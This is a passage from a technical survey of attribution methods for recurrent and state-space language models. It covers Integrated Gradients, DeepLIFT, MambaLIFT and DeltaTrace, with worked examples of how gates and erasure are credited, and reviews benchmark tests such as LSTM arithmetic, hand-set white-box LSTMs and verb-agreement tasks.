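The objection's practical importance depends on how often a word acts mainly by erasing or blocking other content. Negation is an obvious candidate. Arras, Montavon and colleagues applied signal-take-all to an LSTM that rated film reviews. For the class "very negative", the negation "n't" or "not" had a negative score before words such as "waste" and "horrible", and a positive score before "funny" and "good". The negations thus had sensible signs, although the gates received no relevance.

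One likely reason is that an LSTM feeds its output back into the new content at the next word, so a negation word can influence its neighbours without using a gate. Mamba's scan has no such feedback. A token can still mix with its neighbours through the short convolution and the layers above, but within the scan it affects other tokens' content only through the coefficients that MambaLRP holds constant. The reassuring examples from LSTMs are therefore weak evidence for Mamba.

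For a single scan, one can report the missing effect separately. In the example, the second token's gate path has a Gradient × Input score of −0.576. Listing this score beside the share of 0.731 shows that the token both adds content and suppresses older content. Their sum does not predict the effect of removing the token, because it is the token's Gradient × Input score, which has the opposite sign to that effect.

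## Attribution measured against a reference input

Reference-based methods run the model on the actual input and on a neutral reference input, then divide the difference between the two outputs among the tokens. If a gate is half open in the reference run and nearly closed in the actual one, the method can treat that change as having its own effect on the output. LRP can't do this because it divides the output of a single run, so it has no second gate value for comparison.

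The reference determines what counts as a change. For example, if an LSTM has no biases, all-zero embeddings set every sigmoid gate to $\sigma(0)=0.5$ in the reference run. The method therefore compares each gate with one that lets half of the signal through, not with a closed gate.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. With $e$ for the actual embeddings and $e^0$ for the reference embeddings, the score of token $i$ is

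$$R_i = \sum_k \big(e_{i,k}-e^0_{i,k}\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e^0+s(e-e^0)\big)}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,ds .$$

The number $s$ moves all the embeddings together, from the reference at $s=0$ to the actual text at $s=1$. By the chain rule, adding up the scores gives the integral of the output's rate of change along this line:

$$\sum_i R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{ds}F\big(e^0+s(e-e^0)\big)\,ds = F(e)-F(e^0).$$

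Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It is a form of conservation in which the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on the reference input. It holds for LSTMs, Mamba models and hybrids without special rules for gates or memory.

Averaging along the line also corrects for saturation. In the earlier example, a layer outputs $\sigma(10k-5)\,v$, and Gradient × Input gives the gate feature $k$ a score of only $0.066\,v$ at $k=1$, where the sigmoid is flat. With $v$ fixed and a reference of $k=0$, the line crosses the steep middle of the sigmoid, and Integrated Gradients gives $k$ a score of $0.987\,v$, which equals the full change in the output.

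Integrated Gradients can also give a large score to a memory that the layer has erased. Suppose the same feature closes a retention gate, so that the layer keeps $1-\sigma(10k-5)$ of an old memory $h$, and the reference has $k=0$ and an empty memory. The final output is only $0.007\,h$, but Integrated Gradients gives the old memory $+0.500\,h$ and the token that erased it $-0.493\,h$. These scores make the erasure visible, whereas the scores from Gradient × Input are near zero. However, a reader who looks only at the positive scores could conclude that the erased words are still in memory.

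### The cost in repeated passes

Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes about $m$ times as much computation as Gradient × Input. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 points sufficient to keep the error within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies the method to a language model, averages over 128 references. It uses 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

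Steep gates are one reason for such numbers. If the gate in the example were ten times steeper, $\sigma(100k-50)$, ten evenly spaced points would give $k$ a score of about $2.5\,v$ instead of $v$, because one point would fall on the steepest part of the gate and its gradient would be applied to a tenth of the line.

Normalization layers can cause a similar problem when the reference is zero. They rescale their input, so the first block of a Mamba model receives almost the same vector at every point except those very close to $s=0$. If an embedding's entries have a mean square of 1 and the layer's stabilizing constant is $10^{-5}$, the normalized vector reaches 95% of its final length within the first 1% of the line, so evenly spaced points miss most of the change. Using a mask token's embedding as the reference largely avoids this, because the line normally stays well away from zero.

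Completeness can be used to check whether the numerical integral uses enough points. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed scores and the output difference equals the numerical error of the integral. This gap measures only the error in the total, and errors in individual scores can be proportionally larger or cancel in the sum.

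### DeepLIFT and the secant slope

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, avoid the repeated passes. Their method, DeepLIFT, records every internal value in the actual and reference runs and then makes one backward pass. At an activation function $f$ it replaces the slope of the tangent with the slope of the secant, the straight line through the two recorded points:

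$$f'(z)\quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{f(z)-f(z^0)}{z-z^0}.$$

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the derivative of $f$ with the slope of the secant between the reference input and the actual input $z$. Multiplying this slope by the change in $z$ gives exactly the change in $f$, even if $f$ is flat at $z$. If the two inputs are almost equal, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

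For a linear layer, the slopes are the weights, and the bias cancels when the reference output is subtracted. The backward pass multiplies the slopes along each path through the network and sums the products, as ordinary backpropagation does. A token's score is the sum, over its embedding dimensions, of the resulting slope times the change from the reference.

For the LSTM cell state of 3, the secant slope of tanh from a reference of 0 is $0.995/3=0.332$, which is also the ratio that LRP uses. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT and LRP coincide whenever the reference is zero, the network has no biases and every activation function is zero at zero. A sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so the two methods treat it differently. At $z=0.01$, LRP's ratio is about 50, while the secant slope from 0 is $(\sigma(0.01)-0.5)/0.01=0.25$. A method based on differences can therefore send relevance through a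 gate without inflating it, which removes a practical reason for assigning gates no relevance.

Shrikumar and colleagues also show how a shared reference handles redundant inputs. Suppose a network outputs $\min(1,\,i_1+i_2)$ and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, and both derivatives are zero, so removing one input at a time and Gradient × Input both give each input zero attribution. DeepLIFT compares the output with its value at a reference where both inputs are zero, and assigns half of the increase of 1 to each input. A prompt that states the same fact twice could produce this pattern.

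According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the Rescale rule gives the same attribution as Integrated Gradients at a single activation function. The two can differ across several layers, because multiplying secant slopes does not generally give the average gradient of the whole network.

DeepLIFT's scores can therefore depend on how someone writes the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks that compute the same function of $x_1$ and $x_2$:

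$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, both versions output 1. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT assigns $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the version on the left, and 2 and −1 for the version on the right. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions because it depends only on the function.

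### Products in DeepLIFT

The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, so it doesn't specify how to treat a gate multiplied by a signal. Ancona and colleagues used ordinary derivatives for these products and found that DeepLIFT's attributions in LSTMs no longer summed to the difference between the output and the reference output. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$ the output is 4, but with a zero reference DeepLIFT gives each input 4, for a total of 8. Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4.

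*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) applies DeepLIFT to recurrent text models, using all-zero embeddings as the reference and treating gates as fixed weights. With DeepLIFT, this signal-take-all approach can leave part of the output difference unexplained because the gates have different values in the reference run.

A rule for products already existed. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, an earlier version of DeepLIFT, expand the change in a product $ab$ as

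$$ab - a^0b^0 = \Delta a\,\Delta b + a^0\,\Delta b + b^0\,\Delta a .$$

The terms $b^0\Delta a$ and $a^0\Delta b$ belong to one factor each. The term $\Delta a\,\Delta b$ exists only because both factors changed, and the rule gives each of them half of it. This amounts to multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's actual and reference values:

$$R_a = \tfrac12(b+b^0)\,\Delta a, \qquad R_b = \tfrac12(a+a^0)\,\Delta b .$$

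In Ancona and colleagues' example, this symmetric rule assigns each input an attribution of 2. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper lists recurrent networks as an open question, but two methods from late 2026 build on the symmetric rule to handle current recurrent layers.

### MambaLIFT

Kakati and Puhan designed MambaLIFT for the image classifier VMamba. It uses secant slopes for the activation functions, including the softplus and exponential that turn a token into a retention factor, and symmetric rules for the products. Its scan has the update

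$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \tau_t B_t u_t,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the step size, written this way to keep $\Delta$ for differences, and $u_t$ is the input to the scan.

The term that writes to memory has three factors, all of which depend on the current token. Expanding the change in a product $abc$ gives terms in which one, two or all three factors change. MambaLIFT gives a single change to its own factor, half of each pairwise term to each of the two factors involved, and a third of the triple term to each factor:

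$$R_a = b^0c^0\Delta a + \tfrac12 c^0\Delta a\,\Delta b + \tfrac12 b^0\Delta a\,\Delta c + \tfrac13\Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c .$$

Suppose the step size rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the write coefficient from 0 to 2, and the input from 0 to 3. The written amount then rises from 0 to 9. The step size gets $\tfrac13\cdot 1\cdot 2\cdot 3 = 2$ of this increase, and the write coefficient and the input get 3.5 each. Gradient × Input would give all three an attribution of 9.

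The retained memory is a product of two factors, and the symmetric rule splits its change as

$$\Delta(A_t h_{t-1}) = \tfrac12\big(A_t+A_t^0\big)\,\Delta h_{t-1} + \tfrac12\big(h_{t-1}+h_{t-1}^0\big)\,\Delta A_t .$$

The term with $\Delta h_{t-1}$ passes back to earlier tokens, so relevance moves through memory scaled by the average of the actual and reference retention factors. The term with $\Delta A_t$ goes to the current token, because that token changes how much the layer retains. If the token lowers retention while the memory is positive, this term is negative, so the token gets a negative score for erasing memory. MambaLRP has no such term because it treats the coefficients as constants.

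The step size affects both retention and writing, so MambaLIFT adds the step size's slopes from the two routes before passing the sum back to the token. It treats reading from memory as another two-factor product and accounts for how normalization layers change their scale between the runs. Constants cancel in the difference between the runs' outputs, so the scores sum to that difference apart from rounding error.

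The rules are algebraic and do not require image inputs, but Kakati and Puhan tested them only on versions of VMamba with one state value per channel and no output gate. A Mamba language model has larger states and an output gate. The symmetric rule can also split that gate's product, but Kakati and Puhan leave gated models for future work.

### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, apply similar rules to language models. They measure how much less likely a stored response becomes when the model cannot read certain prompt tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the quantity to explain is the log-probability of the response,

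$$F(x;y)=\sum_t \log p\,(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The reference run replaces every prompt token under study with an end-of-sequence token. The response stays the same, and the model receives the response tokens before position $t$ in both runs. DeltaTrace divides the change in log-probability among the replaced tokens in one backward pass. A positive score means the token supported the response, and users can add up the scores of the tokens in a phrase or sentence.

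Prompt tokens that are identical in the original and reference runs always score zero, even if the model relies on them. If the response copies a fact from the prompt and later uses it, the copy remains in the reference run, so scoring only the final answer may attribute little to the prompt. Scoring the whole response also includes the step at which the model copied the fact.

An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, and masking changes both the weights and the values. DeltaTrace can follow gradients through attention because it handles both changes. Its symmetric rule multiplies the change in values by the average weights and the change in weights by the average values. The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the queries and keys.

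The softmax needs its own rule because its outputs always sum to 1. For each weight $p_i$, DeltaTrace computes the logarithmic mean of its actual and reference values,

$$\ell_i = \frac{p_i-p_i^0}{\ln p_i-\ln p_i^0}, \qquad \Delta p_i = \ell_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_j \ell_j\,\Delta z_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the query–key score before the softmax. Subtracting the weighted average removes any shift common to all scores, which would not change the weights. Suppose that two tokens start with weights of 0.5 each and a score increase of 2.197 raises one of them to 0.9. The derivative at the final weights predicts a change of only 0.198, while this formula gives the actual 0.4. DeltaTrace uses the same construction for the final softmax over the vocabulary.

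### One Gated DeltaNet update

Liang and colleagues write a Gated DeltaNet update in small steps. With keys along the rows of the memory matrix $S$ and values along its columns, the layer computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
T_t &= \alpha_t S_{t-1} && \text{fade the old memory}\\
r_t &= T_t^\top k_t && \text{look up the value stored at the key}\\
u_t &= \beta_t\,(v_t - r_t) && \text{compute the correction}\\
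S_t &= T_t + k_t u_t^\top && \text{write it to memory}\\
o_t &= S_t^\top q_t && \text{read with the query}
\end{aligned}
$$

Masking a prompt can change the old memory, the value, the key, the query and both gates at once. The output difference then includes effects that arise only because several of these changed together, and the attribution method needs a rule for assigning those effects.

Suppose the memory holds a single number, and the key, the query and $\alpha_t$ equal 1 in both runs. In the reference run, the old memory and the new value are 0 and the write gate $\beta$ is 0.5, so the output is 0. In the actual run, the old memory is 4, the new value is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, so the correction is $0.8\times(1-4)=-2.4$ and the output is $4-2.4=1.6$.

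One way to explain the 1.6 is to change the coefficients (the gates, key and query) first and then the contents (the memory and value). Moving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.8 has no effect while the memory and value are both 0. When the contents then change, the old memory and the new value each contribute 0.8. If the contents change first instead, while $\beta$ is still 0.5, the old memory contributes 2 and the new value 0.5. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 then lowers the output by 0.9.

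| Order of changes | Old memory | New value | Write gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients first | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Contents first | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 1.60 |
| Average | 1.40 | 0.65 | −0.45 | 1.60 |

Both orders account for the full difference, and there is no basis in the model for choosing one, since both sets of changes happen together. DeltaTrace averages the two results, which gives the write gate some credit for overwriting and keeps the total unchanged.

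DeltaTrace averages the orders once for the whole sequence in a layer, whereas MambaLIFT averages at every product. Over long distances, this choice affects how much credit an early token gets. Suppose a stored value passes ten later tokens whose retention is 0.9 in the actual run and 0.5 in the reference run. Averaging at every step multiplies the relevance carried back to the value by $0.7^{10}=0.028$. Averaging the two complete orders multiplies it by $\tfrac12(0.9^{10}+0.5^{10})=0.175$, about six times as much. Both choices conserve the output because the remainder goes to the tokens that raised the retention.

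### The two-token example with a zero reference

In the two-token example, setting both tokens to zero sets both gates to 0.5 and the final memory to 0, so the difference to explain equals the whole output of 1.787. Integrated Gradients scales both tokens from zero to their actual values of 4 and 1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= 4\int_0^1 \big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\big[\sigma(4s)+4s\,\sigma'(4s)\big]\,ds = 1.457,\\
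R_2 &= \int_0^1 \Big[\sigma(s)+\sigma'(s)\big(s-4s\,\sigma(4s)\big)\Big]\,ds = 0.330 .
\end{aligned}
$$

A four-point approximation, at $s=0.25$, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, gives scores of 1.450 and 0.286. Their total is within 3% of the output, but the second token's score is 13% too low, so a small gap in the total does not guarantee that each score is accurate.

For the symmetric rule, the memory after the first token rises from 0 in the reference run to 3.928, and the whole increase is attributed to the first token. The second token's retention factor falls from 0.5 to 0.269, with an average of 0.384. The first token's attribution is therefore $0.384\times3.928=1.510$. The second token's attribution is 0.277, which is 0.731 for what it writes minus 0.454 for lowering the retention.

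| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.132 | 0.155 | 1.288 |
| LRP, coefficients held constant | 1.056 | 0.731 | 1.787 |
| LRP, proportional or absolute rule | 0.989 | 0.799 | 1.787 |
| LRP, half rule at every product | 0.528 | 1.259 | 1.787 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 1.457 | 0.330 | 1.787 |
| Symmetric product rule, zero reference | 1.510 | 0.277 | 1.787 |
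| Fall in output when the token is set to zero | 1.056 | −0.177 | 0.880 |

The reference-based scores for the second token are much lower than its LRP scores because they include the erasure. They are still positive, although removing the token raises the output.

### Why different answers conserve the same output

The output for each combination of tokens explains these differences. With only the first token present and the second set to zero, the output is 1.964. With only the second present, it is 0.731. If the tokens acted independently, the output for both would be 2.695. The actual output is 1.787, which is 0.908 lower, because the second token erases part of what the first one stored. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) calls such a joint effect a synergy, whether positive or negative, and shows that attribution methods differ in how they distribute synergies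 among the inputs.

With constant coefficients, LRP subtracts the whole joint effect, 0.908, from the first token, whose content the layer erased, and nothing from the second, which caused the erasure. The symmetric rule subtracts 0.454 from each. Integrated Gradients subtracts 0.507 from the first and 0.401 from the second. Each method's scores add up to 1.787 because it subtracts the joint effect once. Removing one token at a time subtracts the joint effect from both tokens, so those effects add up to only 0.880.

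The half rule of LRP also conserves the output, but it raises the second token's score above the 0.731 that this token produces alone, even though the joint effect lowers the output. Conservation allows this because it fixes only the sum of the two tokens' scores, not how that sum is divided between them.

Integrated Gradients and the symmetric rule can both be defended as fair. Sundararajan and colleagues show that every path from the reference to the input gives scores that sum to the difference in output. Adding the second token before the first gives the constant-coefficient scores, 1.056 and 0.731. The opposite order gives 1.964 and −0.177. In this example, the symmetric rule averages the scores from the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does to divide a joint result.

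Integrated Gradients instead changes both tokens together along a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also call a preference between their method and the Shapley value somewhat subjective.

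For a plain product of two inputs, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each factor half. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that they agree on all multilinear functions, which are linear in each input when the others are fixed. They can differ when the same input appears more than once in a term. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) show this in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* with the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$. Integrated Gradients gives a third of the joint term to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value gives each half.

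Mamba contains products of this kind. An earlier token's contribution to the output at a later token is the product of the earlier token's content, its write vector and the later token's read vector. With step sizes held fixed, no biases and a zero reference, Integrated Gradients assigns two thirds of this contribution to the earlier token and one third to the later token. The symmetric rule gives each token half, and MambaLRP assigns all of it to the earlier token.

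Such choices also affect the scores of trained models. Kakati and Puhan varied MambaLIFT's rules in the smaller VMamba on 1,000 images and measured how closely the pixel rankings agreed, with a correlation of 1 meaning identical rankings. Splitting the three-factor product in two stages instead of all at once kept the correlation above 0.99, while changing the factors one after another lowered it to between 0.83 and 0.85. Carrying relevance through memory with only the actual retention factors gave 0.94, and using only the reference factors gave 0.54. All these versions conserved the output difference, but when the joint terms were dropped, the scores added up to about −1% of it. Most changes of reference altered the rankings more than any of the conserving rules did. These results are for an image model, and the effect sizes may differ in language models.

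## Tests in which the correct attribution is known

Conservation cannot show which attribution method is right, so researchers also use tasks whose designer knows in advance which inputs should receive credit. For example, a researcher can hide a pass code in pages of filler, ask the model for it, and check whether the highest scores fall on the code. With an ordinary film review, researchers cannot tell whether a strange score comes from a poor method or from a model that processes the review strangely.

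A designed task reduces this doubt but rarely removes it. The designer knows which inputs determine the correct answer, but the model may instead rely on a cue in the text that the designer overlooked or a value stored in a gate. A good result is therefore more informative than a bad one. When the scores pick out the right inputs far more often than a trivial rule would, the model probably uses those inputs and the method finds them, but when the scores miss those inputs, either the method or the designer's assumption about the model may be wrong.

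### Arithmetic with one memory cell

In a 2019 comparison of attribution methods, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step has two slots. At two randomly chosen steps, the first slot is zero and the second holds a number to add or subtract. At every other step, the first slot holds a random number that the model should ignore, and the second is zero. For example, in the sequence (0.7, 0), (0, 0.9), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.5), the sum is 1.4 and the difference is 0.4. The design has no separate markers because it would be unclear how much credit a marker deserves.

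The LSTM has one memory cell and a linear output without a bias, so it has 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 such models for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. They tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. Because the output is a sum or a difference, the score of each number added or subtracted should be proportional to its value, with a negative sign for the second number in subtraction. The ignored numbers should score zero.

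The comparison also includes contextual decomposition, which runs the LSTM once for each word and splits the hidden state into a part due to that word and a part due to everything else. The table shows how strongly the two numbers' scores correlate with their values, and the share of the summed absolute scores that falls on those two steps.

| | Addition: 1st, 2nd number | Share | Subtraction: 1st, 2nd number | Share |
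|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1 | 100% | 1, −1 | 100% |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, half rule | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, proportional rule | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |
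| LRP, absolute rule | 0.07, 0.12 | 18% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15% |

Only Gradient × Input and signal-take-all LRP pass both tasks. The proportional and absolute rules do hardly better than an even spread of scores over the 13 or 14 steps, which would put about 15% on any two of them. Subtraction is harder than addition because the model has to store which number came first.

The failures of occlusion and contextual decomposition probably have different causes. Every training input contained two relevant numbers, so Arras and colleagues suspect that setting one to zero disrupts the models' predictions. Occlusion would then correctly measure how a model behaves on an input it was not trained to handle. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linear approximations inaccurate.

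Gradient × Input does surprisingly well given how badly it violates conservation in Mamba. On addition, its scores typically miss the model's output by about 0.05, compared with 0.001 for signal-take-all LRP. On subtraction, both miss it by 0.02 to 0.03. The task's design helps explain why Gradient × Input does well, because the numbers have to enter these one-cell models as new content, which the cell state accumulates. The gates don't need to carry the numbers' values, so the gate path has little opportunity to distort the gradient. The same design favours signal-take-all, which assumes that gates carry no information of their own.

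That assumption becomes less safe in larger models. When Arras and colleagues gave the LSTM more memory cells, signal-take-all gave worse results, which suggests to them that the network had also begun to store the numbers in its gates. The same can happen with addition if all the numbers are positive, probably because a gate can represent a positive size but not a sign. These variants change the model's solution but not the task or the correct answers. Arras and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

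Their chapter on LSTMs contains an example in which the gate path is essential. An agent moves along a line, collecting coins that count only after it has picked up a money bag. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the final reward, and the network learned to use the money bag to open the input gate of a coin counter. In the sequences they show, signal-take-all assigns relevance to the coins but none to the money bag. The half and proportional rules assign relevance to both, although some stays trapped in the cell. The rules that failed at arithmetic work better here because this network uses its gates differently. The example covers individual sequences rather than a large test set, but it shows that no single product rule suits every LSTM.

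### Networks with hand-set weights

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, chose all the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so how each network computes its answer is known. All four solve their tasks perfectly. The first decides whether a string contains more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to its cell state for each a and subtracting it for each b. Two others check whether the letters of any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc appear in that order, with or without other letters in between. The fourth reads nested brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next.

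The two pair-finding networks give the same classifications but work differently. One keeps running counts of letters and completed pairs. The other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. This second network clears its cell at every step and carries its state forward in the previous output.

To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. Any string of letters is a valid input for this task, so removing letters doesn't produce broken sentences, which complicate such tests on real text. The table gives the average share of the string removed, over 100 random strings. A lower share is better.

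| | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

In the counting network, Gradient × Input and occlusion wrongly give both a's in the string aacb a score of zero, because either a is enough to form a pair with the b. LRP wrongly gives no credit to the first letter of any pair, because that letter doesn't add to the count of completed pairs itself but only allows a later letter to do so.

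In the automaton network, Gradient × Input, the plain gradient and LRP give a score only to the last letter, wherever the pair is. Occlusion does better because replacing a letter's vector with zeros has the side effect of resetting the automaton to its starting state. A letter therefore gets a score only if the letters after it, read alone, would be classified differently from the whole string. That score measures the loss of the letter and everything before it.

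The bracket network computes the top of its bracket stack with a saturated tanh, which is completely flat at the relevant values, so all gradient-based scores are zero, including those of Integrated Gradients. LRP does not use the slope of tanh and, as expected, finds the matching bracket. It also gives smaller scores to other unclosed brackets, which correctly reflects how the network encodes its stack.

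LRP has its own numerical weakness. In the network that compares a's with b's, it assigns zero relevance to every letter in an opening stretch with equal numbers of both, such as the first four letters of aabbb. The cell state returns to zero after such a stretch, and Hao tested whether this was the cause by making the gates slightly less saturated. These zero-relevance stretches appeared in 0.2% of the strings when the average cell state after such stretches was −0.0087, and in 99.8% when it was −0.0000033.

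The stabilizer in the epsilon rule can explain this, because it absorbs most of the relevance of values close to zero. With the $\epsilon = 0.001$ used here, the cell state passes on 90% of its relevance in the first case and 0.3% in the second. MambaLRP needs no stabilizer, so it should avoid the problem.

Another experiment varied how strongly the counting network's new content saturates. When the content was almost fully saturated, Gradient × Input returned only zeros, while Integrated Gradients still gave nonzero scores. However, the Integrated Gradients scores differed visibly between networks whose counting steps differed by less than 0.001 and whose classifications were identical. In theory, the method depends only on the function a network computes, but these tiny differences in the function changed the explanation.

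These networks are extreme cases. Hao sets some gates to $\sigma(50)$, which rounds to 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic, and a trained gate is unlikely to be that saturated. A single Mamba scan could not use the automaton's design, because its coefficients don't depend on its previous output. The experiments show that these failures can occur in an LSTM that solves its task perfectly, but they don't measure how common the failures are in trained language models.

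### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Natural text is less controlled, but two tests on trained text models come close to having a known correct attribution. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from many posts to 20 newsgroups and joined them in groups of ten. A classifier then assigned a topic to each hybrid document. If it chose electronics, the word with the highest attribution score should come from an electronics post.

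The agreement test uses Wikipedia sentences cut off before the verb. The model predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and the attribution method should give its highest score to the subject. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject is "link", although "editor" is closer to the verb. For the main results, Poerner and colleagues counted only the roughly 1.4 million sentences for which the model predicted the right form.

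The models tested were LSTMs, GRUs and quasi-recurrent versions of both (QLSTM and QGRU). A quasi-recurrent network computes its gates from a short convolution over the input instead of from its past output, so it is the most similar to Mamba of the architectures compared. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top-scoring word was in the right place.

| | Hybrid: LSTM | QLSTM | GRU | QGRU | Agreement: LSTM | QLSTM | GRU | QGRU |
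|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 25 | 33 | 45 | 47 | 63 | 19 | 48 | 23 |
| Gradient × Input | 59 | 72 | 79 | 76 | 73 | 56 | 81 | 62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60 | 68 | 81 | 68 | 78 | 84 | 90 | 87 |
| Occlusion of one word | 60 | 77 | 78 | 73 | 86 | 86 | 91 | 85 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 79 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 86 | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| LIMSSE | 83 | 86 | 85 | 87 | 67 | 63 | 62 | 62 |
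| Random word | 22 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | – | – | 66 | 67 | 66 | 67 |

LRP beats Gradient × Input in every column. The gap is largest for agreement in the quasi-recurrent networks, where Gradient × Input does worse than choosing the word before the verb. DeepLIFT, with gates treated as fixed weights, is always within one percentage point of LRP. Passing the arithmetic test guarantees little, since Gradient × Input passed it but finds the right part of a hybrid document only 59% of the time with the LSTM.

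Integrated Gradients does much better than Gradient × Input on the agreement task, but hardly any better for the LSTM on hybrid documents. Poerner and colleagues had attributed the LSTM's poor gradient scores to a saturated tanh, a problem that averaging gradients along a path should correct. They suggest that the 50 points they used on the path may have been too few.

LIMSSE, the paper's own method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on short pieces of the text. It does best on hybrid documents. It does poorly on agreement because its pieces contain at most six words and the subject is often further than that from the verb. A ranking of methods from one test therefore doesn't hold for the other.

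The answers treated as correct in both tests are imperfect. In a hybrid document, a passage from an electronics post may contain nothing about electronics, and a sentence from another group may contain a good clue. In "few if any events in history", "few" signals a plural verb as well as the subject does. Poerner and colleagues argue that the percentages are still useful for comparing methods, even if their absolute values are not exact. This is reasonable as long as such exceptions affect all methods about equally, but the comparison would be unfair to a method that is especially good at finding unexpected clues.

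They also scored the classifiers' attributions against lists of relevant words made by a person. For the LSTM, Gradient × Input selected a listed word in 14% of documents and LRP in 74%. But these lists contain the words a person would look for, and may omit words that the classifier uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so it can help a classifier identify that topic. In one example, LRP highlighted the surname but the human annotator did not.

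Wrong predictions can also test attribution methods, because a model that predicts the wrong verb form may have relied on another noun with that form. In these cases, LRP gave the top score to a noun matching the wrong prediction 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 34% to 46% for Gradient × Input and about 12% for a random word. This suggests that LRP scores reflect what the model did, not just what a good model should do.

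### Early and late signals in time series

None of the tests so far systematically varies the position of the relevant inputs, which is necessary to measure fading. Ismail and colleagues generated sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features per step. In one block of steps and features, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only this block identified the class. They scored the inputs by the size of the plain gradient, not by Gradient × Input.

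On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the scores and the block was 0.000 for blocks in the first 30 steps, 0.000 for blocks in the middle and 0.019 for blocks in the last 30. The early blocks are weak evidence of a fault in the gradient, because the LSTM had barely learned to classify those sequences and got only 53.4% of them right. The middle blocks are stronger evidence, because the model classified almost all of those sequences correctly. The overlap measure also compares the size of the gradient with the size of the inputs, including noise, so a low overlap can reflect a difference in scale as well as an error in location.

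Ismail and colleagues proposed a change to the LSTM, called input-cell attention. Instead of reading only the current input, the cell reads several weighted averages of all inputs so far:

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^\top)\big).$$

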